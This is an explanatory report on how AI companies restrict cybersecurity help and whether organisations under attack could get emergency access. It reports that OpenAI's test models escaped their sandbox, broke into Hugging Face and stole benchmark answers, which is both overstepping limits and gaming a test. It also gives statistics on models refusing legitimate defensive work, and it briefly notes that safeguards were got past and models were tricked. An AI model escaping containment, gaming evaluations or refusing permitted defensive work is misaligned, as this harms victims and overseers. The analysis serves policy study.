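# Emergency access to restricted AI hacking capabilities for incident responders

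## How do AI companies restrict hacking capabilities, and who gets access?

AI companies limit the cybersecurity help that their strongest models give ordinary users, because an attacker could use much of the same help. Vetted-access programmes relax these limits for people and organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked, but those checks can take days or weeks. Emergency access is a proposed exception that would give an organisation under attack a similar relaxation, for a limited time, before the normal checks could finish.

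In 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to study an intrusion with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked every forensic query, according to *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Allens. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run vetted-access programmes for cybersecurity, but their programme pages described no emergency route in late November and early December 2026. US drug law already has two exceptions comparable to emergency access. Expanded access, or compassionate use, lets a patient get an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial, and emergency use authorization lets the Food and Drug Administration permit an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency.

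### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Attackers and defenders may ask an AI the same question. An incident responder, a person or firm that investigates and contains cyberattacks and repairs the damage, may need to know which passwords a malicious program on a hospital server looks for and where it sends them. A criminal who hopes to copy the program would want the same information. In a plainer example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer preparing a patch or from somebody looking for a way in.

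The security newsletter AppSec Santa reports that in spring 2026 its author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to explain how a worm called Shai-Hulud stole login tokens, and Claude Code refused. After Anthropic approved the author for its vetted-access programme, Claude Code answered the same question with a full technical breakdown.

Companies use three kinds of safeguards to handle such requests. They train the model to decline, so that, for example, a request to steal credentials gets a written refusal. They also run filters, which are separate automated classifiers that can block a request, slow it or pass it to another model, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Finally, they monitor accounts, which requires keeping records of what users send. At Anthropic, people normally review what the filters flag as part of this monitoring.

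The filters are broad. Van de Meer's *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, one of them stopped Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 mid-session and switched the work to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so the evidence may trigger them, rather than the question. This is a problem for incident responders, whose prompts are full of the attacker's own material, along with live passwords and internal machine names, as an opinion piece in Cyber Security News points out.

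Approval for access can remove a model's filters without removing its trained refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test on requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting around a login check or chaining several exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users. Removing the filters for approved defenders raised this only to 2.0%, because the model's trained refusals were still in place. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. The test set consists of the most aggressive requests, so the 2.0% is weak evidence of how the same model treats a responder with a malware sample.

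Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* (July 2026 version) separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, from "high risk dual use", such as exploiting a vulnerability, which defenders also have reason to do. Anthropic's filters block both by default, and approval unlocks only the dual-use work.

These safeguards also block a lot of legitimate work, as the companies acknowledge. Anthropic writes in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), Cornelißen describes a developer who asked Claude Code in November to look for simple security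 holes in a personal project. It found one, but the safeguards then stopped the work, and the developer finished with an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the original provider's filters because its parameters are public. Cornelißen notes that Anthropic's usage policy expressly allows security research on one's own systems. The filters can still block such research, though Anthropic does not count a block as a breach of its rules.

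### Where incident responders run into the limits

Incident response has roughly five steps, which overlap in practice. Responders detect that something is wrong, often from an automated alert. They investigate how the intruder got in, what the intruder touched and whether the intruder is still there. They contain the damage by cutting off machines and accounts. They remove the intruder's programs and fix the weakness that let the intruder in. Finally, they recover by restoring systems from backups and watching for the intruder's return.

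Much of incident response needs no special permission. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to sort security alerts, review code and patch known problems. An AI model's help with isolating a server or restoring a backup should be uncontroversial, because these tasks require little knowledge that an attacker lacks.

Investigation is harder because someone has to take the malicious program apart to learn what it did, and AI filters may interrupt that work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed malware analysis among the tasks that the filters on its general models may interrupt. The later steps depend on this analysis, because responders who do not know how the program hides cannot be sure they have removed it.

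Confirming a repair later raises the same problem. After the hospital patches the hole, a strong check is to run the attack again and see that it fails, which requires a working exploit. Both companies split this work between two levels of access. Anthropic allows "vulnerability triage and validation" at its lowest level and exploit development only at the next one up. OpenAI likewise puts patch validation in its lower tier and exploit validation in its upper one. At either company, the lower tier is probably enough for a responder who has recovered the attacker's exploit from a log, but probably not for one who has to write the exploit from scratch.

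### How the programmes grew

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to have fewer requests blocked, and a few organisations could get more permissive models. Anthropic started with a group of large technology and security firms. On 7 April, it gave them a preview of Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model and not on general release, under the name Project Glasswing, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). About nine days later, it released Claude Opus 4.7 with real-time filters and opened the Cyber Verification Program for professionals whose work the filters hindered.

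OpenAI had meanwhile announced, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), that it would extend its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added tiers and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. On 7 May it released a successor in limited preview, with *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In June Anthropic also promised to expand its programme, but conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

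The current arrangements date from the second half of the year. On 10 August, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The same month, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5 through security partners, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Google launched its Fairwind Program on 2 September, and Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three on 6 October. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity checks and monitoring, according to Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026).

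Anthropic's target for answering applicants rose from two business days in July to seven in October. By December, it had separate targets for its two lower access tiers and none for the highest. Any quoted waiting time may soon be out of date.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page described the three tiers below. Two of them mention penetration testing and red teaming, which both mean attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

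| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
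| Specialized Access | Authorised attack testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic's Defense Access is the relevant tier for incident responders, and it is fairly generous. It explicitly covers incident response and, like the other two tiers, includes Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic recommends it for most operators of critical infrastructure. It reserves Specialized Access for teams that test systems such as power grids and flight systems, and reviews each application for that tier with the US government.

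Some activities are off limits in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic warns that approved users may still find permitted work blocked.

Higher tiers have stricter security conditions. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) and that it replaces its API keys, the credentials programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof must resist phishing, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. It also requires evidence of competence, which a response firm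 may already have, since full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, is enough for a security firm.

Participants in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption covering Anthropic's Claude Fable or Mythos models. This is a drawback for hospitals, because the evidence from an attack may well contain patient records.

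Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to use the models for clients must first be approved for a tier, then apply again for each service it sells, with a target turnaround of about one week. The usual arrangement is a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work that staff have reviewed. A firm that serves clients without this approval can be removed from the programme.

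### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI divides the work similarly between two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers incident response, malware analysis, detection rules and patch validation. Daybreak Red, which is only for businesses and other organisations, covers penetration testing and exploit development. It also gives access to the specialised cyber models, though GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

The bigger difference between OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's is which models they unlock. As of 21 November 2026, OpenAI reduced refusals for Blue users on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users had the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red lifted them. OpenAI says it is working to extend Astra to Blue. It has reason to be cautious, since Astra was the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk,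 as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI also warned at the time that Astra's safeguards might halt legitimate tasks by mistake. Still, a hospital with Blue gets an older model for malware analysis, while a hospital with Anthropic's lowest tier gets Mythos 5.2.

Individuals who apply for Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and at least one physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. Organisations go through a separate process. In both cases, approval takes effect only when someone switches Daybreak on, and on the newest models they must do this for each request.

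OpenAI forbids members to extend Daybreak to third-party customers, outside users or customer-facing products. How this applies to a hired response firm is not entirely clear. OpenAI lets members work on systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation to test or analyse them, which would seem to cover a firm whose own staff examine a client's server at the client's request. But it also describes Daybreak as being for "approved internal use only" and refers anyone with externally facing work to a partner programme. A cautious firm would want written clarification before an incident.

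Joining Daybreak does not exempt members from data retention. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if the user had opted out. After complaints, its safety lead Fouad Matin told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data to prevent abuse.

### How long would a hospital wait?

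Take a hospital that has no approval from anyone and finds ransomware on its network at two o'clock on a Saturday morning.

With Anthropic, the hospital applies for Defense Access. Only an owner or administrator of its account can submit the form, which asks for the hospital's legal name, address and business registration number. Someone must also attest to its security controls, even though an intruder may have staff passwords. If the hospital applies immediately and Anthropic meets its two-day target, an answer comes early on Monday, or by Tuesday evening if the target is in working days, as it was in July. The answer may be a request for more information, and it comes by email, which the hospital may not receive if the attack has taken down its mail server. On some plans, an administrator must then turn on the access. A hospital that uses Claude through a cloud provider waits about five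 more business days for the Mythos models, and one that Anthropic turns down must wait seven days to reapply.

If the response firm that the hospital hires that night also has no access, it waits longer than the hospital. It first needs its own Defense Access, which takes two days, and then approval for client work, which takes about a week. It can therefore lawfully use the models on the hospital's systems around the Monday of the following week, nine days after the attack. If it needs to develop exploits, it waits two weeks or more for Red Team Access. A firm that already has a tier but no approval for client work waits about a week. A firm that has both can start immediately, because Anthropic approves the service, not each client.

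Anthropic doesn't say whether the hospital could get its own Defense Access approval and add the hired responders to its account. It addresses a similar question only for Red Team Access, where it says an outside testing firm should apply for itself.

The total delay at OpenAI can't be calculated because the company publishes no review time, but the smaller delays are known. An individual analyst without a physical key has to find one on a Saturday. A change to a project's settings may not take effect for 15 minutes. An analyst who has lost every other way to sign in and uses a recovery key faces a 48-hour security wait. OpenAI's support staff cannot shorten that wait or overturn a failed verification.

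Google doesn't commit to a response time either. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists healthcare among the sectors that get early access through Google's programme, and participants may extend that access to their internal incident response teams. But applicants must go through their Google Cloud account team and a background check on the organisation, and on its *Fairwind Program* page, Google DeepMind promises eligible applicants a reply only "as soon as we can".

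Some people have gained access much faster than the published targets. AppSec Santa describes an application to Anthropic that was submitted at noon and approved at 3:27 the same afternoon. Van de Meer reports going through the process on the day the filter was triggered. Both accounts are volunteered anecdotes that predate the three-tier system. Neither involved responding to an attack on an organisation, and neither shows how quickly a hospital could get access at the weekend.

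A faster route may exist informally. OpenAI mentions that some individuals hold Red access "as an exception", though nobody can apply for one, and a large customer can contact its account manager. But no emergency route for organisations under attack appears on Anthropic's programme page of 2 December, in OpenAI's overview of 21 November or troubleshooting guide of 28 November, or on Google's page of 28 November. OpenAI's *Daybreak* front page, as it stood on 1 November, advertised help with investigating threats and supporting response, but gave no way to request that help urgently.

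## What happened when AI models refused to help during live attacks?

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Commercial models refused to help with much of the company's investigation, so its engineers finished the work with an open-weight model on their own machines. They later learned that the intruder was a group of OpenAI's models. In October, the maker of the programming tool OpenCode was reportedly also refused help, though far less is known about that case. Researchers have measured how often models refuse legitimate defensive requests, but only for models from 2024. There is good evidence that safeguards obstruct responders, but much weaker evidence that this has made an attack worse.

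### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder got into the company's systems through a malicious dataset. Hugging Face automatically processes the datasets that people upload, and this one exploited two weaknesses in that process. One let a dataset supply its own loading code, and the other let an attacker hide commands in a configuration file. This gave the intruder access to one processing machine. From there it took control of the underlying server, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters, or groups of linked servers, over a weekend.

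The attack reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that this finding rested on the company's own investigation.

An AI system carried out the whole attack without a human directing each step. Its first action came at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and its last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's technical report of 27 July. The system took about 17,600 actions, or roughly 160 an hour, and did most of the work in a single day. Forlini (2026) notes in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed. The defenders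 still had to pick out the ones that had succeeded.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of these events and wanted to reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and tell real damage from decoys. It also wanted "indicators of compromise", traces such as file names and network addresses that show where else an intruder has been.

Hugging Face first gave this job to commercial models, which meant sending them large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and material from the channel the intruder used to control its programs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's view, they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

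The first disclosure did not name the models. The technical report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work", as Forlini reports. The Allens briefing describes a blanket refusal, but the technical report is probably more accurate because it is the victim's later and more detailed account. It does not give the number of refused requests or establish whether the models' training or the separate filters caused the refusals.

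Hugging Face then switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's material and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face wrote that with AI analysis it did "in hours what would usually take days".

The claim is plausible. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each of 17,000 events would need about 47 hours. But experienced responders search and filter logs with ordinary software, so assuming they would read every line by hand favors the AI. Hugging Face also gave no exact times and did not have a second team do the work without AI. Its comparison between AI and no AI shows what a victim could lose without a usable model, but Hugging Face had GLM 5.2. It lost the time it spent on the blocked attempts, plus anything Opus or Fable might have found that GLM 5.2 missed.

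### The attacker was OpenAI

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters it uses for customers.

The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, which the environment used to install software packages, and escaped through it. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, so they broke in and took the solutions from its production database. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an internal research model was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

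According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI, which had an obvious reason to help, then admitted Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme, at least a week after the intruder's last action. OpenAI says Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and analysing it with open models when the two teams made contact. The case can't show how well vetted access works in an emergency, because Hugging Face didn't have it during the emergency.

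The Hugging Face intrusion is also an unusual case from which to draw conclusions about attackers, because the developer had turned off the model's safeguards. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face supposed that the intruder was using either an open-weight model or a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules. OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. Hugging Face was right that the intruder worked without restrictions, but an ordinary criminal with a customer account would have faced some.

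### OpenCode's stolen keys

OpenCode is an open-source AI programming assistant. Its Console service stores a team's API keys for AI models and uses them on the team's behalf, so members can share access without each having the keys. On 16 October 2026, somebody got into an old system that OpenCode was retiring. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, whose keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers may have leaked, according to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026).

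OpenCode linked the theft to a "large-scale distillation attack". Distillation trains one model on another's answers. This takes a huge number of queries, which an attacker with stolen keys can charge to someone else.

Customers soon noticed unauthorised charges. One reported $400 on an Anthropic account, and another reported about €200 on Google's services and a suspended project, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenCode 遭攻击*. FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026) describes a one-day bill of more than $1,700. These figures come from customers, and nobody has published a total. OpenAI or Anthropic alerted some customers to unusual use before OpenCode's warning reached them on 17 October. 新智元's *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (2026) reports that Anthropic cancelled every Claude key it suspected had leaked.

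OpenCode's co-founder reportedly said that AI models began refusing requests partway through the company's investigation, and that the work improved after OpenAI gave the company access to Daybreak Blue, the lower of its two access tiers. If so, this is the closest thing to a test of emergency access, because a victim was approved while it still had work to do. Blue removes only the filters, so the improvement would also suggest that filters had caused at least some of the refusals.

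But one person's before-and-after impression is weak evidence. Investigators learn more about an attack and word their questions better as they work, so the later part of an investigation may go more smoothly even without Blue. Measuring the improvement would require running the same requests with and without Blue.

It is also unclear whether faster analysis would have prevented much of the harm to OpenCode's customers. The most urgent step was to cancel the keys, which doesn't require AI. A good investigation could have helped OpenCode work out sooner whose keys were at risk, but OpenCode had emailed the affected users by the day after the breach. Most of the reported spending seems to have happened overnight, before many of the victims knew anything was wrong.

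### Reading an attack and writing one

Hugging Face wanted the models to analyze an attack that had already happened, which is different from asking them to create a new one, even when both requests contain the same commands.

In its August announcement of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI gave an example of the second kind, a request for a complete program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the Chrome browser's login cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to write it, with or without the filters. Anyone who received that program could use it immediately. By contrast, a summary of which commands worked on Hugging Face's servers, and which credentials they exposed, would be of little use to anyone except Hugging Face and the intruder.

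Filters that also check the evidence have trouble distinguishing an attack from a victim's record of it. If OpenAI's production safeguards would have recognised the July attack as it happened, similar safeguards could well react to the same commands when the victim pastes them in from a log.

One possible remedy is to judge a request by what the answer would add. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating each request on five things:

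- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm that attack could do
- how technically complex the work is
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

The ratings depend on the technical substance of the request, not the user's stated intent, so an attacker gains nothing by posing as a hospital. On this scheme, Hugging Face's log analysis should score low on the first count and high on the fourth, while the Mac program would score roughly the opposite.

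Allowing models to analyze attack material but not to write it would not be perfectly safe, however. An attacker could get help by pasting in a log of failed commands and asking why they failed. The rule would also block some defensive work, such as writing an exploit to check that a repair holds. Still, the refusals at Hugging Face concerned analysis, which is less dangerous. An exception only for analyzing existing attack material would have met the company's need without allowing models to produce new tools.

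### How often models refuse defenders

The most careful measurement of refusals comes from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request for defensive help is legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges between students and three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama 3.3). The models refused 12.2% of requests overall, but the rate varied greatly by task.

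| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways in) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and counted vague general advice and suggestions to consult a professional along with outright refusals. The study looked only at single exchanges, so it didn't track whether students got help by rephrasing a question after a generic answer. The figures therefore show how often a first request failed, which is higher than the share of tasks on which the models never helped.

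Models refused none of the students' log analysis requests, but Hugging Face could not get its log analysis done. This is probably because the students' requests shared little vocabulary with attacks, while Hugging Face's log consisted of attack commands. The name of a task is therefore a poor way to predict whether a model will help with it.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of those that did not. But a request's overall meaning predicted refusals better than individual words did. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions based on a numerical representation of that meaning scored 0.83, while predictions based on attack-related words and claims of authorisation scored 0.57. The models seem to have learned that certain subjects are dangerous, and much defensive work falls within those subjects.

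Claiming authority did not help. Requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the rest. Students may have been more likely to mention their role when asking for something sensitive, which would account for part of the gap. Campbell and colleagues tried to address this by removing the claim of authority from refused requests and asking again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But if they repeated only the requests that had failed, the rate could not have risen, and some requests would probably have succeeded on a second try even if left unchanged. The safer conclusion is that claiming authority does not reliably help, rather than that it backfires. Responders therefore cannot rely on explaining the emergency to the model, and any exception has to work through their account.

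All three models date from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Newer models may understand context better, but companies have also added separate filters since then. Nobody seems to have published a comparable refusal rate for current models on real incidents.

The evidence for 2026 is a collection of smaller reports. Anthropic says the filters on its Fable 5 model pass work to an older model in under 5% of sessions, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* (2026). That average covers all users, most of whom are not doing security work. If one session in twenty concerned security, the filters could divert all of them and the overall figure would still be only 5%. Box also mentions a researcher at the training organisation SANS whose incident response and basic forensics work went to the older model. This is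 milder than a refusal because the researcher still got an answer, though from a less capable system.

Some practitioners have adapted by continuing to use older models. A security specialist named Krell told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes records that investigators recovered from hackers who used AI to break into at least 14 companies. The investigators report that Claude's safeguards stopped them several times while they were building a tool to analyse those records. By contrast, in more than 1,000 of the hackers' own sessions, OpenAI's Codex raised one policy violation and Claude nine, which is at most one session in a hundred.

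The two figures are not directly comparable, so they don't prove that the safeguards stop the wrong people. The hackers used GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before Anthropic introduced its real-time filters with Opus 4.7, and the investigators did not say how many of their own requests went through. Their report does show that attackers used commercial models for a great deal of work with few interruptions, at least before companies tightened the safeguards.

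### Did the delay matter?

At Hugging Face, the refusals probably slowed the investigation more than the containment. The log that the company analysed already held more than 17,000 of the eventual 17,600 or so actions, so the attack was over or nearly over by then. The company's own disclosure connects the blocked requests with this log analysis, although Forlini writes that Hugging Face first tried to "fight the attack" with Anthropic's models, which suggests a more urgent use.

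A larger delay seems to have come before anybody asked a model for help, and emergency access to a better model can't help a company that has not yet noticed an intruder. The intruder at Hugging Face was active for four and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face's later list of repairs includes changing its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which presumably had not been happening.

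The harm from refusals can't be quantified because the disclosure omits when the first request failed, when the defenders switched to GLM 5.2, and what the intruder did in between. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, argues that every refused request delays defenders. That is surely true, but a delay does harm only if the intruder is still inside or the defenders are waiting for the analysis before making a decision.

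The people making these complaints have their own interests. Hugging Face's business depends on open-weight models, and four days after the disclosure its site carried *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a guide to running one for cyber defence. This is a reason for caution about the lessons the company draws, but not much reason to doubt that the refusals happened, since OpenAI itself acknowledges that safeguards like these can block legitimate defensive work. Hugging Face also said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

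This case is a poor guide to how much harm a refusal could do to other victims, for two reasons. First, the intruder was looking for test answers and was not trying to destroy anything. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever it tried a potentially destructive command on the cloud system, it used a setting that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang would have run the command for real. Second, the victim had the hardware and expertise to use a large open-weight model in its investigation, which few hospitals have.

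For a victim without that alternative, the speed of the attack matters a great deal. The intruder at Hugging Face did most of its work within one day, and the thieves in the OpenCode case ran up large bills overnight. Anthropic's July target was to answer applications within two business days. If Hugging Face had applied on the Monday afternoon when it cut the intruder off, it could have expected an answer by Wednesday 15 July, the day before it published its disclosure. GLM 5.2 had taken only hours. A hospital with no model of its own that discovered a similar intruder on the first day would still be waiting for approval after most of the attack was over.

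## Would approval in advance, or a self-hosted model, be enough?

For most organisations, preparing before an attack is better than asking for an exception during one, because nobody then has to make an urgent decision about access. An organisation can get approval ahead of time, hire a security firm that already has access, or keep an open-weight model ready. AI companies could also build filters that recognise forensic work, so that fewer defenders need approval. These measures would reduce the need for emergency access, but even together they would not cover some small victims that no AI company has vetted, response firms that join mid-attack without access, and approved users who suddenly need a higher tier.

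### The case for favouring defenders

Vetted-access programmes are a form of "differential access", which means giving defenders AI capabilities earlier or more fully than everyone else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that restrictions alone can't keep a capability from determined attackers, who can use open models slightly behind the best ones, steal a model, or build their own. If AI companies refuse everyone in the meantime, defenders have no chance to prepare before they face these attackers, a situation the paper calls an "offensive overhang".

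The paper proposes restricting models more tightly as they become more dangerous. Companies would promote the weakest models widely, release stronger ones in tiers, and keep the most dangerous for a select few. In the paper's sample tiers, major software suppliers and security vendors get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers get partial access, and everyone else gets the ordinary version.

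Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, shows how long such a head start can last. Its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Within about five months, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger, but the timing is not in dispute. The defenders had only a few months, and they still had to fix the vulnerabilities after finding them.

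Differential access is less well suited to emergencies. The paper proposes choosing defenders by how securely they can use a model and how much other people depend on them, neither of which changes much during an attack. It acknowledges that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders, and that water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities are often "target-rich, cyber-poor". Its main answer is to favour suppliers and service providers whose work protects many others. Members of one of its sample schemes, called a "rapid response force", would reduce software vulnerabilities and improve threat detection rather than help victims.

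### Approving everyone in advance

Most of OpenAI's early members were not cyber-poor. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (April 2026) listed 17 organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or asset managers, and the rest were technology and security companies. OpenAI acknowledged that not every organisation has a round-the-clock team to deal with incidents, and committed $10 million in credits to help. The first recipients were security companies, some of which work on open-source software.

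In September, OpenAI made a much larger offer, committing $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). It aims to see this used within six months. It gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources. The priority list does not name hospitals, though the announcement mentions health systems elsewhere.

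Finding, checking and training the organisations that have not applied is probably a bigger obstacle than money. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces by then, and $1 billion divided among them would be $500,000 each, presumably at OpenAI's own prices. To reach the others, OpenAI is working with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which gives threat intelligence and incident-response support to thousands of US public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. This is sensible, but the pilot covers only "an initial group" of public-sector and water defenders.

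Responders may also get access through governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes an agreement that gives federal, state, local and tribal governments free licences and half-price usage, along with more support for their cyber defenders, but lower prices don't by themselves remove any filters. OpenAI also offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak in September to protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, or about 16 a day. If that team gets access, one approval could help many victims that never applied for access themselves.

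After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access to Daybreak and technical assistance. Teams used this help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm the fixes while the water kept running. This is a useful precedent for emergency access, but OpenAI doesn't say how soon after the attacks teams got access, and it describes repair work rather than investigation.

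Approving every potential victim in advance is unrealistic because each would have to apply before being attacked. A clinic whose only IT worker is already behind on software updates is unlikely to apply to three AI companies for something it may never use. Approving every small clinic in a country would also create thousands of poorly guarded accounts for the sake of the few attacked in a given month, and *Asymmetry by Design* warns that defenders with privileged access become valuable targets. An AI company could instead verify clinics in advance and leave their access switched off until an attack, but it would then need a procedure for switching it on quickly, and that procedure would be most of an emergency access system.

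### Using a security firm's access

A victim without approval can hire a company that has it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including the consultancies Accenture, KPMG and PwC and the security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Partners can use the models in work for customers, which OpenAI says includes incident response. The customer needs no approval of its own because the model stays with the partner.

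OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes two versions of this arrangement. In a product integration, the model does a fixed job inside security software that the customer already uses. A managed service is run by the partner's staff, as at Anthropic. The managed service is better suited to responding to an attack, since responders cannot know in advance what they will need to ask.

More than half of the 16 partner uses that OpenAI describes mainly involve finding and fixing weaknesses before an attack. SentinelOne's is closer to what a hospital hit by ransomware would need, because its experts use the models to analyse malware and evidence of a compromise. For a victim that already has a contract with such a firm, this probably solves the problem, because the firm has access, experienced people and a reason to maintain both.

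The arrangement fails if the firm available to the victim is not a partner. A firm could not join during an attack, because joining takes an application, discussions with OpenAI, and a period of building and testing a service. OpenAI also does not promise applicants admission or a timetable.

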